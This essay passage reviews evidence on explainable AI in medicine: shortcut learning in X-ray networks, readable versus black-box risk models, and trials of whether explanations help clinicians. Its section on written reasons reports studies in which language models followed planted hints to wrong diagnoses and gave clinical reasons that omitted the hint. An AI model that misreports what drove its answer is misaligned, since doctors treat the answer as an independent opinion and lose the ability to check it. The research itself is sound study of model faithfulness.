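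The training data made mistakes likely because the 408 films of COVID-19 patients came from journal figures and websites, while the 112,120 films of other patients came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the films, separated the two groups perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues assembled a second collection, from one region of Spain, in which they expected fewer such differences.

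Networks trained on either collection had an AUC above 0.99 on held-back films from the same collection. DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 on films from the other collection. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

Saliency maps then suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the letters marking a film's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to alter films so that negative ones looked positive and positive ones looked negative. It changed the lungs much as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers and borders.

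To test the maps, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive film and a negative one. The network's predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative film rose from about one in a million to about 50%, while the probability for the positive film fell only from more than 99.9% to just under 99%. Both changes were larger than almost all of those from 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a film also raised the predicted probability.

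The study by DeGrave and colleagues supports using explanations to investigate a model's faults. This is narrower than their conclusion that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. The test on outside films showed that something was wrong, the heat maps suggested what it might be, and the swaps confirmed it, all without requiring an explanation for a doctor at the bedside.

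Outside testing might not have been enough, because some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. The networks could recognise a patient's sex on films from either collection, so if more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, sex would have helped on the outside test too. That cue would stop working as soon as the disease reached men and women equally, so it could do harm even though a reliabilist might say that a cue which works everywhere is harmless.

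A different laboratory reported a similar finding about markers in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, where Grad-CAM showed that another COVID-19 prototype relied heavily on the letter "R" on the film. One possible reason is that hospitals in badly hit regions used machines that add the letter automatically.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A letter on a film is easy to see and sits in one place. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artefacts in training images, so they knew which networks relied on one, and checked whether explanations would reveal that reliance to a user who didn't know what to look for. They tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps and similar methods, tests for a named concept inside the network, and lists of the training images that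 most influenced an output.

All the explanation methods were ineffective when the user didn't know about the artefact, particularly one such as a blurred background. A blur covers the whole area behind the subject, so the colour in any one part of a heat map gives little hint of it. The traces of a portable X-ray machine could be equally hard to spot. Heat maps and related methods could also wrongly indicate that a network depended on an artefact.

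*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some of these methods may detect unknown artefacts after all, and proposes a different way of scoring them. This kind of evaluation compares explanations from networks that rely on an artefact with explanations from networks that don't. A hospital usually has only the network it bought and no clean version to compare it with, so its staff could still miss a difference that shows up in the laboratory.

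An auditor can tolerate much of this unreliability because she can test what the maps show. If they colour the markers on 400 of her 5,000 films, she can swap the markers and measure the effect on the model's output. If the maps were wrong, she has lost only an afternoon's work. She can still miss a shortcut, so she also needs outside films and separate results for portable machines.

The radiologist has one film and a few minutes. She could do a crude version of the swap if the software let her blank out the rib crossing and run the film again. A large fall in the score would suggest that the crossing had mattered, although the network might be reacting to the grey square left in the film, which is unlike anything in its training data. With the heat map alone, she can't check whether the crossing affected the score. Whether such maps improve clinicians' decisions is a separate question that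 requires experiments on clinicians.

### Reasons written by a language model

Many language models produce a different kind of explanation called a chain of thought, a series of written steps that leads up to the answer. A doctor can read it like a colleague's note. Researchers can test it without seeing the model's weights by changing something in the question and checking whether the answer and the stated reasons change together.

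*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, traces this approach to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a question could influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models rationalised their answers to realistic, unaltered questions, at rates that varied widely between models.

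In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied such tests to medicine. They gave 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Newer models have since replaced all three. Without interference, the models answered between 86% and 92% of the questions correctly.

The researchers then added a hint to each question saying that a particular option was correct. When the hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. A text-matching program counted the mentions and may have missed subtle ones, but its results matched those of people who checked a sample.

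Following the hint can be reasonable, since a person who trusted the source might do the same, but an explanation that omits the hint can mislead. If a doctor types that the referring physician suspects lung cancer, a model could return lung cancer with a paragraph of clinical reasons that doesn't mention the suspicion. The doctor might then treat the answer as an independent second opinion.

Not every irrelevant cue had much effect. When the right answer in all the worked examples was "B", the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. Afolabi and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark, MedOmni-45°, which used seven kinds of hint. No model tested on it combined strong performance with safe behaviour.

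In another test, Afolabi and colleagues took each step of the model's written reasoning, blacked out the matching part of the question and asked the model again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. They infer that the stated reasons often did not drive the answers. They also report that the deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them.

The second claim needs care because it compares the share of wrong answers that deletions corrected with the share of right answers they spoiled, and ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models, so in absolute numbers the deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected. The 10% figure could also occur even if the models had used the deleted information. A textbook case of pneumonia has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray, and someone who used all three clues would give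 the same diagnosis without the fever.

The same problem may affect a result in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested several models on 150 questions of the same type. Correct answers often scored lower than incorrect ones on its measure of whether the cited concepts had influenced the answer. Easy questions tend to contain more clues than are needed to answer them, and models get easy questions right, so redundancy could explain part of the difference. Still, a doctor can't assume that the reasons an accurate model gives are the ones that led to its answer.

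Researchers disagree about how to interpret such tests. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the position in its title, but it also cites a reply arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint could lead a model to examine option B first, and the reasons it writes down could still help determine the answer. Another paper it cites argues that the faithfulness researchers find depends on how they measure it.

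Exam questions also differ from hospital work. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* notes that the deletion test by Afolabi and colleagues was small and used only multiple-choice questions. According to the review, nobody has a version for free text or for records that follow a patient over time. The review also describes MamaBench, which uses pairs of cases that differ in one fact, chosen to change the correct diagnosis. This avoids the problem of redundant clues because the answer should change, but MamaBench covers only one specialty and tests the answer rather than the reasons.

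### Looking inside the model

Written reasons and heat maps leave people to infer what happened inside the network. Examining the network's internal activity is more direct. In activation patching, which works like the marker swap but inside the network, researchers copy part of that activity from one case into another and check whether the output changes to match. If copying one part from a cancer film made a healthy film score as cancer, that would be good evidence that the decision depended on that part.

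There is still little evidence that examining a network's internal parts gives clinicians more faithful accounts. Someone who finds an influential part still has to decide what it represents, and the name they give it may fit badly. Methods that start from a named concept avoid this step, but they were among those that failed to reveal unknown artefacts in 2022. Testers have to choose the concepts, so they won't check whether a model relies on signs of portable machines unless they have already thought of that possibility.

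Another obstacle is that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not release the models' weights, so Afolabi and colleagues could only change the questions and read the replies. A hospital that uses one of these models can't patch the model's internal activity either, so it would have to trust the vendor's account of what the vendor found inside.

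## Whether a readable model costs accuracy

A hospital that distrusts heat maps could buy a model that people can read directly. London objects that a simpler model may be less accurate, and that lower accuracy harms patients. Many researchers assume this trade-off exists. Hatherley and colleagues quote a 2016 announcement by the US defence research agency DARPA that described an inherent tension between how well a system predicts and how easily people can understand it. The best-known evidence comes from the pneumonia project behind the asthma example, and several accounts of that project name the wrong model.

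### Which model learned the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to lower the cost of care by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The group included members of a pneumonia research team and machine-learning researchers (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support*, 1995). *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, including neural networks, logistic regression and a program that learns if-then rules.

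*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule-learning program produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana had worked on the original project. Logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, had learned the same thing. Nobody saw the rule in the neural networks, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it too. London writes instead that a neural network ranked asthmatic patients as less likely to die. Theunissen and Browning also attribute the finding to a neural network, and add that medical professionals broadly ignored the system.

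The networks never reached patients, because the researchers ruled them out before a planned clinical trial. They could have fixed the asthma problem by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients or by removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective and recommended sending these women home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, where they could correct the weight on asthma by hand.

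This choice reduced accuracy. On one set of patients, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On a second set, the networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

### A model that doctors could edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried a newer kind of readable model on the second set of patients. It is called a GA2M, short for a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, and it adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

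$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of inputs that matter in combination. Training fits each curve to the data and keeps only the most useful pairs (10 of a possible 1,035 for pneumonia). Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

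About 10% of the patients in the pneumonia model's data died, which corresponds to a baseline score of roughly −2.2. An age of 86 adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. A patient with both, and nothing else that changes his score, has a total of −0.85 and a predicted risk of death of about 30%. His doctor can see how much his age and fever each contributed. When two inputs interact, the interaction has its own graph, whereas Shapley values would divide it between them.

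Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger dataset, where the task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives each method's AUCs.

| Method | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
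| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct earlier trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M came first on one task and missed first place by 0.0002 on the other. The pneumonia differences are too small, in a test set with about 470 deaths, to establish that the GA2M was the most accurate of the five, but there is no sign that its readability reduced its accuracy. The table omits the old neural networks. Their lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put them at about 0.86, so the GA2M lost little or no accuracy by comparison. Caruana and colleagues report no GA2M result for the patients on whom the networks had led by 0.09, and that larger gap might have remained.

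Logistic regression did worse partly because medical experts had divided age and other input measurements into ranges, such as 18–39 and 40–54 for age. When Caruana and colleagues made a GA2M use the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The graphs also showed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because doctors treated these patients earlier or more aggressively. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

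Testing the model on held-back patients could not have exposed the asthma rule in this way. The asthmatic patients in the test set had presumably received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so the rule helped the model predict their survival. Deleting the rule would probably lower the measured AUC slightly but make the model safer for deciding whom to admit.

A readable model can still be too large to read in full. The hospital readmission model had 4,456 terms, and nobody is going to study that many graphs before approving it. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much they affect a given patient, since usually fewer than 100 matter. That helps with the patient being assessed, but a dangerous term that affects only a few people could go unread until the model is used on one of them.

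### What would have caught the mistake

In a talk, Caruana (2017) said that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, was not safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. An expert would have caught the asthma rule because it contradicts what every doctor knows, but would be less likely to object to a pattern that looks sensible. For example, the pneumonia GA2M gave a lower risk to patients whose blood urea nobody had measured, apparently because doctors don't order the test for people who seem well. This pattern is accurate and harmless unless a hospital starts testing fewer patients to save money, in which case the model could underestimate the risk for sick patients who weren't tested.

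London argues that the asthma prediction was correct under usual care and that the mistake lay in its intended use. The project's own papers support him. Its researchers wanted to know who would be safe at home, but they trained their models on hospital patients. Anyone who compared the purpose with the data could have seen the problem before training a model, for lung disease, chest pain and pregnancy as well as for asthma. But this check would not have shown which patients' scores were badly wrong. London also suggests that the proper use of such a model is to find groups who do poorly under standard care and might benefit from more care.

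Theunissen and Browning blame a misunderstanding that doctors and engineers could have cleared up by working together. Doctors assumed the model compared patients who would all receive the same care, but its predictions were based on the care each kind of patient normally got. Theunissen and Browning doubt a readable system would have helped, because it would only have listed asthma as an important factor, and no single input represented aggressive care.

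The Pittsburgh project does not fit this last claim well, because medical and machine-learning researchers were already collaborating and it was a readable rule that alerted them to the problem. They still needed to know that hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, or they might have mistaken the rule for a discovery. Of the proposed remedies, London's would have worked earliest and most broadly, but reading the model was the one that worked in practice.

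### Accurate predictions that do harm

London's remedy is to check a model for its intended use, but the check can miss harm if it measures only accuracy. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model used to guide treatment can harm patients and still rank them well afterwards.

Suppose a model divides 200 patients into two equal groups, high risk and low risk. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen when a hospital acts on these groupings.

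| | Deaths among 100 high-risk patients | Deaths among 100 low-risk patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care for everyone | 40 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Hospital withholds intensive care from the high-risk group as futile | 60 | 10 | 0.77 |
| Hospital gives the high-risk group extra care | 20 | 10 | 0.60 |

The model's AUC rises if the hospital gives up on the high-risk patients and 20 more of them die, and it falls if the hospital uses the same model to save 20 of them. A manager who judged the software by its AUC would therefore keep the first policy and investigate the second.

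Calibration would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40 deaths in the high-risk group and there were 60 or 20. But a change in calibration is hard to interpret. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions, because it can't have changed what happened to patients. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration, but so will a harmful one. The hospital has to compare the actual deaths with what would have happened under another policy.

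The asthma rule would have failed more visibly. If doctors had sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores, more would have died than the model predicted, and its accuracy would have fallen. Someone monitoring the model might have noticed, but too late for the first patients.

A readable model offers little protection against a self-fulfilling prophecy. Its graphs might show that the oldest patients die most often, which few doctors would question. The harm comes when doctors withhold a treatment that would have helped those patients, and a graph of who died under past care doesn't show who would have benefited from the treatment.

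### Many models with the same accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. Her argument starts from the fact that medical data are limited and noisy. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, which limits how well any model can predict, and many quite different models come close to that limit. Researchers call these models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

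The pneumonia results fit the argument, since five methods with very different structures had AUCs within 0.015 of one another, and three of them were readable. Rudin has also pointed to criminal justice, where a few rules about a person's age and criminal record predict future arrests about as accurately as complicated black boxes.

The argument is weakest where it infers from the existence of many good models that one of them is readable. A data set could allow a million equally accurate neural networks and no accurate short list of rules. Whether an accurate, readable model exists depends largely on the inputs. Doctors know what age and blood urea mean, and can easily follow a curve for each. But the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, and a model with a separate curve for every pixel would be unreadable and inaccurate. Rudin treats the question of which kinds of data allow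 simple models to match complicated ones as a matter for research, so she does not guarantee that they always will.

Two equally accurate models can also disagree about individual patients. The GA2M and LogitBoost have almost the same AUC for predicting hospital readmission, but they could give the same patient quite different risks. Although choosing the readable GA2M loses almost no accuracy overall, its prediction for that patient could be better or worse than LogitBoost's, and the AUC doesn't show which.

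Grote defends readable models, with conditions. He separates a strong version, which allows only simple models such as regressions and small decision trees, from a moderate version, which builds readable parts into a deep network. He thinks the strong version is often unrealistic in medicine, because he doubts that a regression will equal a deep network that performs astonishingly well at a clinical task. He also regards the dispute as empirical, so even if Rudin is right today, a new kind of black box could outperform readable models on a particular task.

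Grote gives a reason to discount some of the black boxes' lead. Developers compete on public benchmark data, and the top models rank highly partly because of quirks in those data. He cites a critical review by Gaël Varoquaux and Veronika Cheplygina, who found that the ranking of the top 10% of medical models on one benchmark was largely noise. A readable model that scores slightly lower might hold up better in another hospital, but no one can know until both models are tested there. Where a real gap remains, Grote would still prefer a stable model whose workings he understands over one that does brilliantly in some conditions and terribly in others.

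### Tables, images and text

Requiring a readable model seems to reduce accuracy very little when the data are tables of clinical variables, such as age, blood results and past diagnoses. Besides the two comparisons by Caruana and colleagues, *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) cites a stroke-risk model by Letham and colleagues that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as the scores doctors already use. The loss of accuracy does depend on which readable models are allowed. For predicting returns to hospital, allowing only logistic regression would have lowered AUC by about 0.03, but allowing GA2Ms as well would have avoided practically all of that loss.

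These comparisons are old, and stronger methods for tabular data have appeared since 2015, including neural networks pretrained on many other tables before they are applied to the hospital's data. A vendor could therefore reasonably claim that readable models no longer match the accuracy of the best alternatives. The vendor can easily test this by training a GA2M on the same patients and publishing both results, and a hospital should be suspicious of a vendor that refuses to do so.

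It is harder for a readable model to match a deep network's accuracy on images. Grote points out that the studies that first showed software diagnosing from images as well as medical experts all used deep networks. A requirement to use only regressions and small trees would exclude the radiologist's X-ray software, and the evidence from tables doesn't suggest that a short list of rules could replace it.

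The moderate version has produced some serious attempts at readable models. Grote's main example is a mammography model that Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues published in 2021. Its developers had radiologists mark the edges of breast lumps in some of the training images, because the shape of the edge helps distinguish cancer from harmless lumps. The network learned typical examples, or prototypes, from these images. Given a new mammogram, it finds the relevant area, compares it with the prototypes and bases its estimate on how similar they are. Training also penalised it for using other parts of the image. In a version for chest films, a radiologist would see an earlier patient's tumour beside the shadow on her own patient's film, and could object that the shadow is only a rib crossing a vessel.

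Radiologists who estimated the chance of cancer from the same kind of images had an AUC of 0.91, and the model scored about 0.07 lower. To find out whether readability reduces accuracy, the model should be compared with an ordinary deep network trained on the same mammograms, not with radiologists. Grote considers it unclear how the model would do in that comparison. He also doubts that the approach will work where medicine doesn't yet know which signs matter, since experts can't mark signs they don't know about.

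Another design, called BagNet, cuts an image into small patches, scores each patch separately and adds up the scores. A heat map of the patch scores is faithful because it shows the same scores that were added to produce the answer. Grote reports that BagNets came close to the best deep networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They may do less well on medical images. A small patch can show a suspicious density, but recognizing an enlarged heart requires comparing its width with the chest's, and no small patch contains both.

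Both designs are also only partly readable. The radiologist could learn that one patch added most of the score, or that the software found it similar to an old tumour, but a deep network still computed the patch's score or the similarity. Grote asks whether a map built into a network's last layers differs much from one that a second program adds afterwards. With BagNet, people can follow how it adds up the patch scores, but not how it computes each one. A regulator who required readable image models would have to say how much of the computation people must be able to follow, and the loss of accuracy would depend on that.

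Large pretrained models further increase the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model. Developers train them on huge general data sets before adapting them to a medical task, which is especially useful in medicine, where privacy rules and rare diseases keep data sets small. A short list of rules fitted to one hospital's patients can't draw on that earlier learning. Grote attributes recent progress in making image models more robust mainly to larger training sets.

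How much is lost by replacing a language model with a readable one depends on the task. A regression can't draft a clinical note or answer an open question, so requiring a readable model would rule out the tool for those tasks. A readable model can compete at predicting an outcome from a patient's notes once someone has turned the text into countable facts. The hospital readmission data already included summaries of doctors' notes among its 3,956 inputs. A language model could extract the facts, such as that the patient smokes and lives alone, and a GA2M could calculate the risk from them. Staff could check each fact against the notes, which they can't do with a risk that the language model produces directly. They would lose any information in the notes that the listed facts didn't capture, and the only way to find out how much that matters is to run both systems on the same patients.

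## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong outputs

Nobody has yet shown that a short list of rules can replace the X-ray software, so the radiologist will probably keep using a black box, and the vendor may add a heat map. She should follow the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation can make her better at one of these and worse at the other.

### What it takes to beat the software

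Suppose the software gives a yes-or-no answer about cancer and is right for 90% of patients, while the radiologist working alone is right for 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the films the software gets wrong are no harder for her than any others. Out of 1,000 patients, both are right about 765 and both are wrong about 15. They disagree about the other 220, or 22%. The software is right in 135 of these disagreements (61%) and the radiologist in 85.

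If she keeps every answer on which they agree, her final accuracy depends on how she settles the disagreements. Let $a$ be the share she settles in her own favour when the software is wrong, and $b$ the share she settles in her own favour when it is right. Then

$$\text{team accuracy} = 0.765 + 0.085a + 0.135(1-b) = 0.90 + 0.085a - 0.135b$$

She does better than the software alone only if $a$ is more than about 1.6 times $b$. The table gives examples with invented values of $a$ and $b$.

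| What the radiologist does | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Right decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Always keeps her own answer | 85 | 135 | 850 |
| Sees only a score (a = 0.6, b = 0.6) | 51 | 81 | 870 |
| Sees a reassuring explanation (a = 0.4, b = 0.2) | 34 | 27 | 907 |
| Sees a revealing explanation (a = 0.8, b = 0.2) | 68 | 27 | 941 |

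The reassuring explanation raises her accuracy from 87.0% to 90.7%, even though she corrects 17 fewer errors than with the score alone. A study that reports only accuracy therefore can't show that an explanation helped anyone catch wrong outputs.

The 1.6 ratio depends on the assumptions. If the software were right 95% of the time, $a$ would have to be about 3.4 times $b$, so a better model is harder for a clinician to improve on. It is also optimistic to assume that the software and the radiologist make errors independently, because some films are hard for everyone. If the 90% software and the radiologist were both wrong about 50 patients instead of 15, $a$ would have to be more than twice $b$, and the team would be right only 95% of the time even if the radiologist resolved every disagreement correctly.

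### Heat maps for radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with a task much like the radiologist's. In it, 113 radiologists in the United States judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Everyone saw the software's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. The software alone caught 71.4% of the lesions. Its published rates imply that it classified 45 of the 50 X-rays correctly, the same 90% accuracy as in the worked example.

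Heat maps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 79.1% to 83.8%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The groups with and without heat maps both found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. These figures imply that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion on about 32% of the healthy films without heat maps and about 23% with them.

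Radiologists with heat maps followed the software's correct outputs more often (82.1%, compared with 72.4% without them) but overruled its wrong outputs less often (50.8%, compared with 57.7%). The software was wrong about only five films, so the lower rate of overruling could easily be due to chance. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that heat maps helped radiologists catch the software's mistakes.

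Hatherley and colleagues rely on this experiment to defend post hoc explanations. They quote its conclusion that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule the software when it was wrong. That is true of the paper's other experiment, in which 48 factory workers at Siemens inspected pictures of circuit boards. Heat maps raised the share of wrong outputs the workers overruled from 86.4% to 96.9%. A worker can probably tell whether a component is missing as soon as the heat map draws attention to the spot, but a faint shadow on a lung may be just as ambiguous after it is highlighted.

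The radiologists with heat maps were right about roughly 79% of the films, well below the 90% for the software alone, but they found far more of the lesions. If a missed cancer is much worse than an unneeded CT scan, a hospital could reasonably prefer the radiologists' decisions, even though the software scores better on the formula above, which counts all errors equally.

Another experiment found almost no benefit from adding a saliency heat map. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with a prediction and a map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the increase from adding the map was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons used the map last, so any benefit from practice should have raised their accuracy with it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically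 impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated this experiment among only eight of its studies, about 16%, that had a low risk of bias.

### A model that was wrong on purpose

Five wrong outputs are too few to test whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this directly by including deliberately biased models. Its 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short written cases of patients in acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Three of the cases came with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half the participants, chosen at random,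 also saw image-based explanations.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, or 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with explanations. Explanations reduced the loss by about 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped. Even a reduction of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

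Unfaithful heat maps can't fully explain why clinicians miss wrong outputs. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could see evidence of the fault on the screen and still did much worse than they had without AI. Perhaps they took the highlighting as a hint about where to look, instead of asking why a model for diagnosing pneumonia would use bone density.

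Explanations may still help despite these results. If the point estimates are right, explanations would raise the share of patients who could get biased predictions before the AI did more harm than good overall, from about a fifth to about a third. But the estimates are too imprecise to show that this improvement is real, and a hospital that knew a fifth of its patients were getting biased predictions should switch the model off rather than add heat maps.

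Automation bias means following a machine's output without checking it adequately. Critics say explanations can make it worse by giving people a reason to stop checking. Hatherley and colleagues cite experiments with conflicting results. One found that post hoc explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, while another found that they reduced overreliance in some circumstances.

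### Reasons in words

A clinician can dispute a written reason more easily than a coloured area on a heatmap. If a language model writes that a lesion has a calcified rim, the radiologist can look for the rim. This check would be useful even if the rim had not influenced the model's answer.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested how written explanations affected the accuracy of 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked alone, and the others saw answers from GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Each answer was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

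The radiologists who read the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got the plain diagnosis, although the confidence interval for the second comparison is wide, from 0.3 to 14.2 points. The list raised accuracy by only 2.5 points over working alone, which could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the argument helped radiologists notice and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the list, but not in comparison with the plain diagnosis. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its argument adopted the wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. Those who saw the plain diagnosis did so 25% or 31% of the time, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. Those who saw the list chose the wrong diagnosis at the top of it between 63% and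 80% of the time.

The argument's advantage over the plain diagnosis may have come partly from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out an argument and in 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the argument still had an advantage. But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all versions of the answer were correct or all were incorrect. That comparison is fairer, but it uses fewer cases and leaves out those in which the form of the answer could have mattered most.

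The radiologists also don't seem to have checked the argument very closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they accepted it 91% of the time if the argument was sound and 94% if the argument contained errors. This is harmless if they had recognised the diagnosis themselves, but less reassuring if they were relying on the argument to decide when to object.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list did so badly because five named options look complete, so people stop thinking of others. That is plausible, but the forms of answer also contained different mistakes. The list's top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for the argument, and the list's mistakes may have been more tempting.

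GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists. The formula for a yes-or-no diagnosis doesn't apply directly here, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to think of the right one. Overruling the model is therefore less likely to improve accuracy on open-ended questions, even for someone who is good at sensing when it is wrong.

### Trust and confidence are different results

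Many studies ask clinicians how they feel about an explanation instead of measuring what they do with it. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that names the features dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and shows where it found them. The 116 clinicians who took part (a figure from *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*) were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more than when they used AI without explanations. The paper's summary contains no claim that their diagnoses were also more accurate.

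A later study of a similar system did find higher accuracy with explanations. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 skin images each. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with AI without explanations and 82.7% when explanations were added. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They all saw the images without explanations first and then saw them again with explanations, so the second look could account for some of the gain.

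Eye-tracking showed that the dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as greater mental effort. The disagreement could have prompted a more careful examination, which a hospital would want, or the dermatologists could just have been confused.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024), a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Two studies found little or no effect, and one had unclear results. In a survey of pathologists described in the review, 70% agreed that explanations had increased their trust. But greater trust is good only if the system is reliable, and the clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues would have done better to trust the biased model less.

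People may also trust a system more just because it offers an explanation. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with no real information produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. Researchers can control for this by giving clinicians deliberately wrong explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) used this control in ten cases. Without telling the clinicians, the researchers shuffled which patient details appeared to have counted for or against a dose. Ten cases are too few to settle much, but a larger trial with the same control would show whether clinicians use the content of an explanation.

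Heat maps changed the radiologists' decisions in the lung-lesion experiment but not their speed, which stayed at about ten seconds per film. That is convenient, but it also suggests that they didn't spend extra time checking the heat maps.

### Why some explanations help more than others

The table shows what happened to accuracy when researchers added an explanation to a system's output. The studies measured accuracy differently, so they can be compared only roughly.

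| Study | Clinicians and task | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | Radiologists, lung lesions | +4.7 |
| *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* | Neurosurgeons, brain scans | +0.8, not significant |
| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary model | Hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | +1.5 (by subtraction) |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | The same clinicians | +2.3, not significant |
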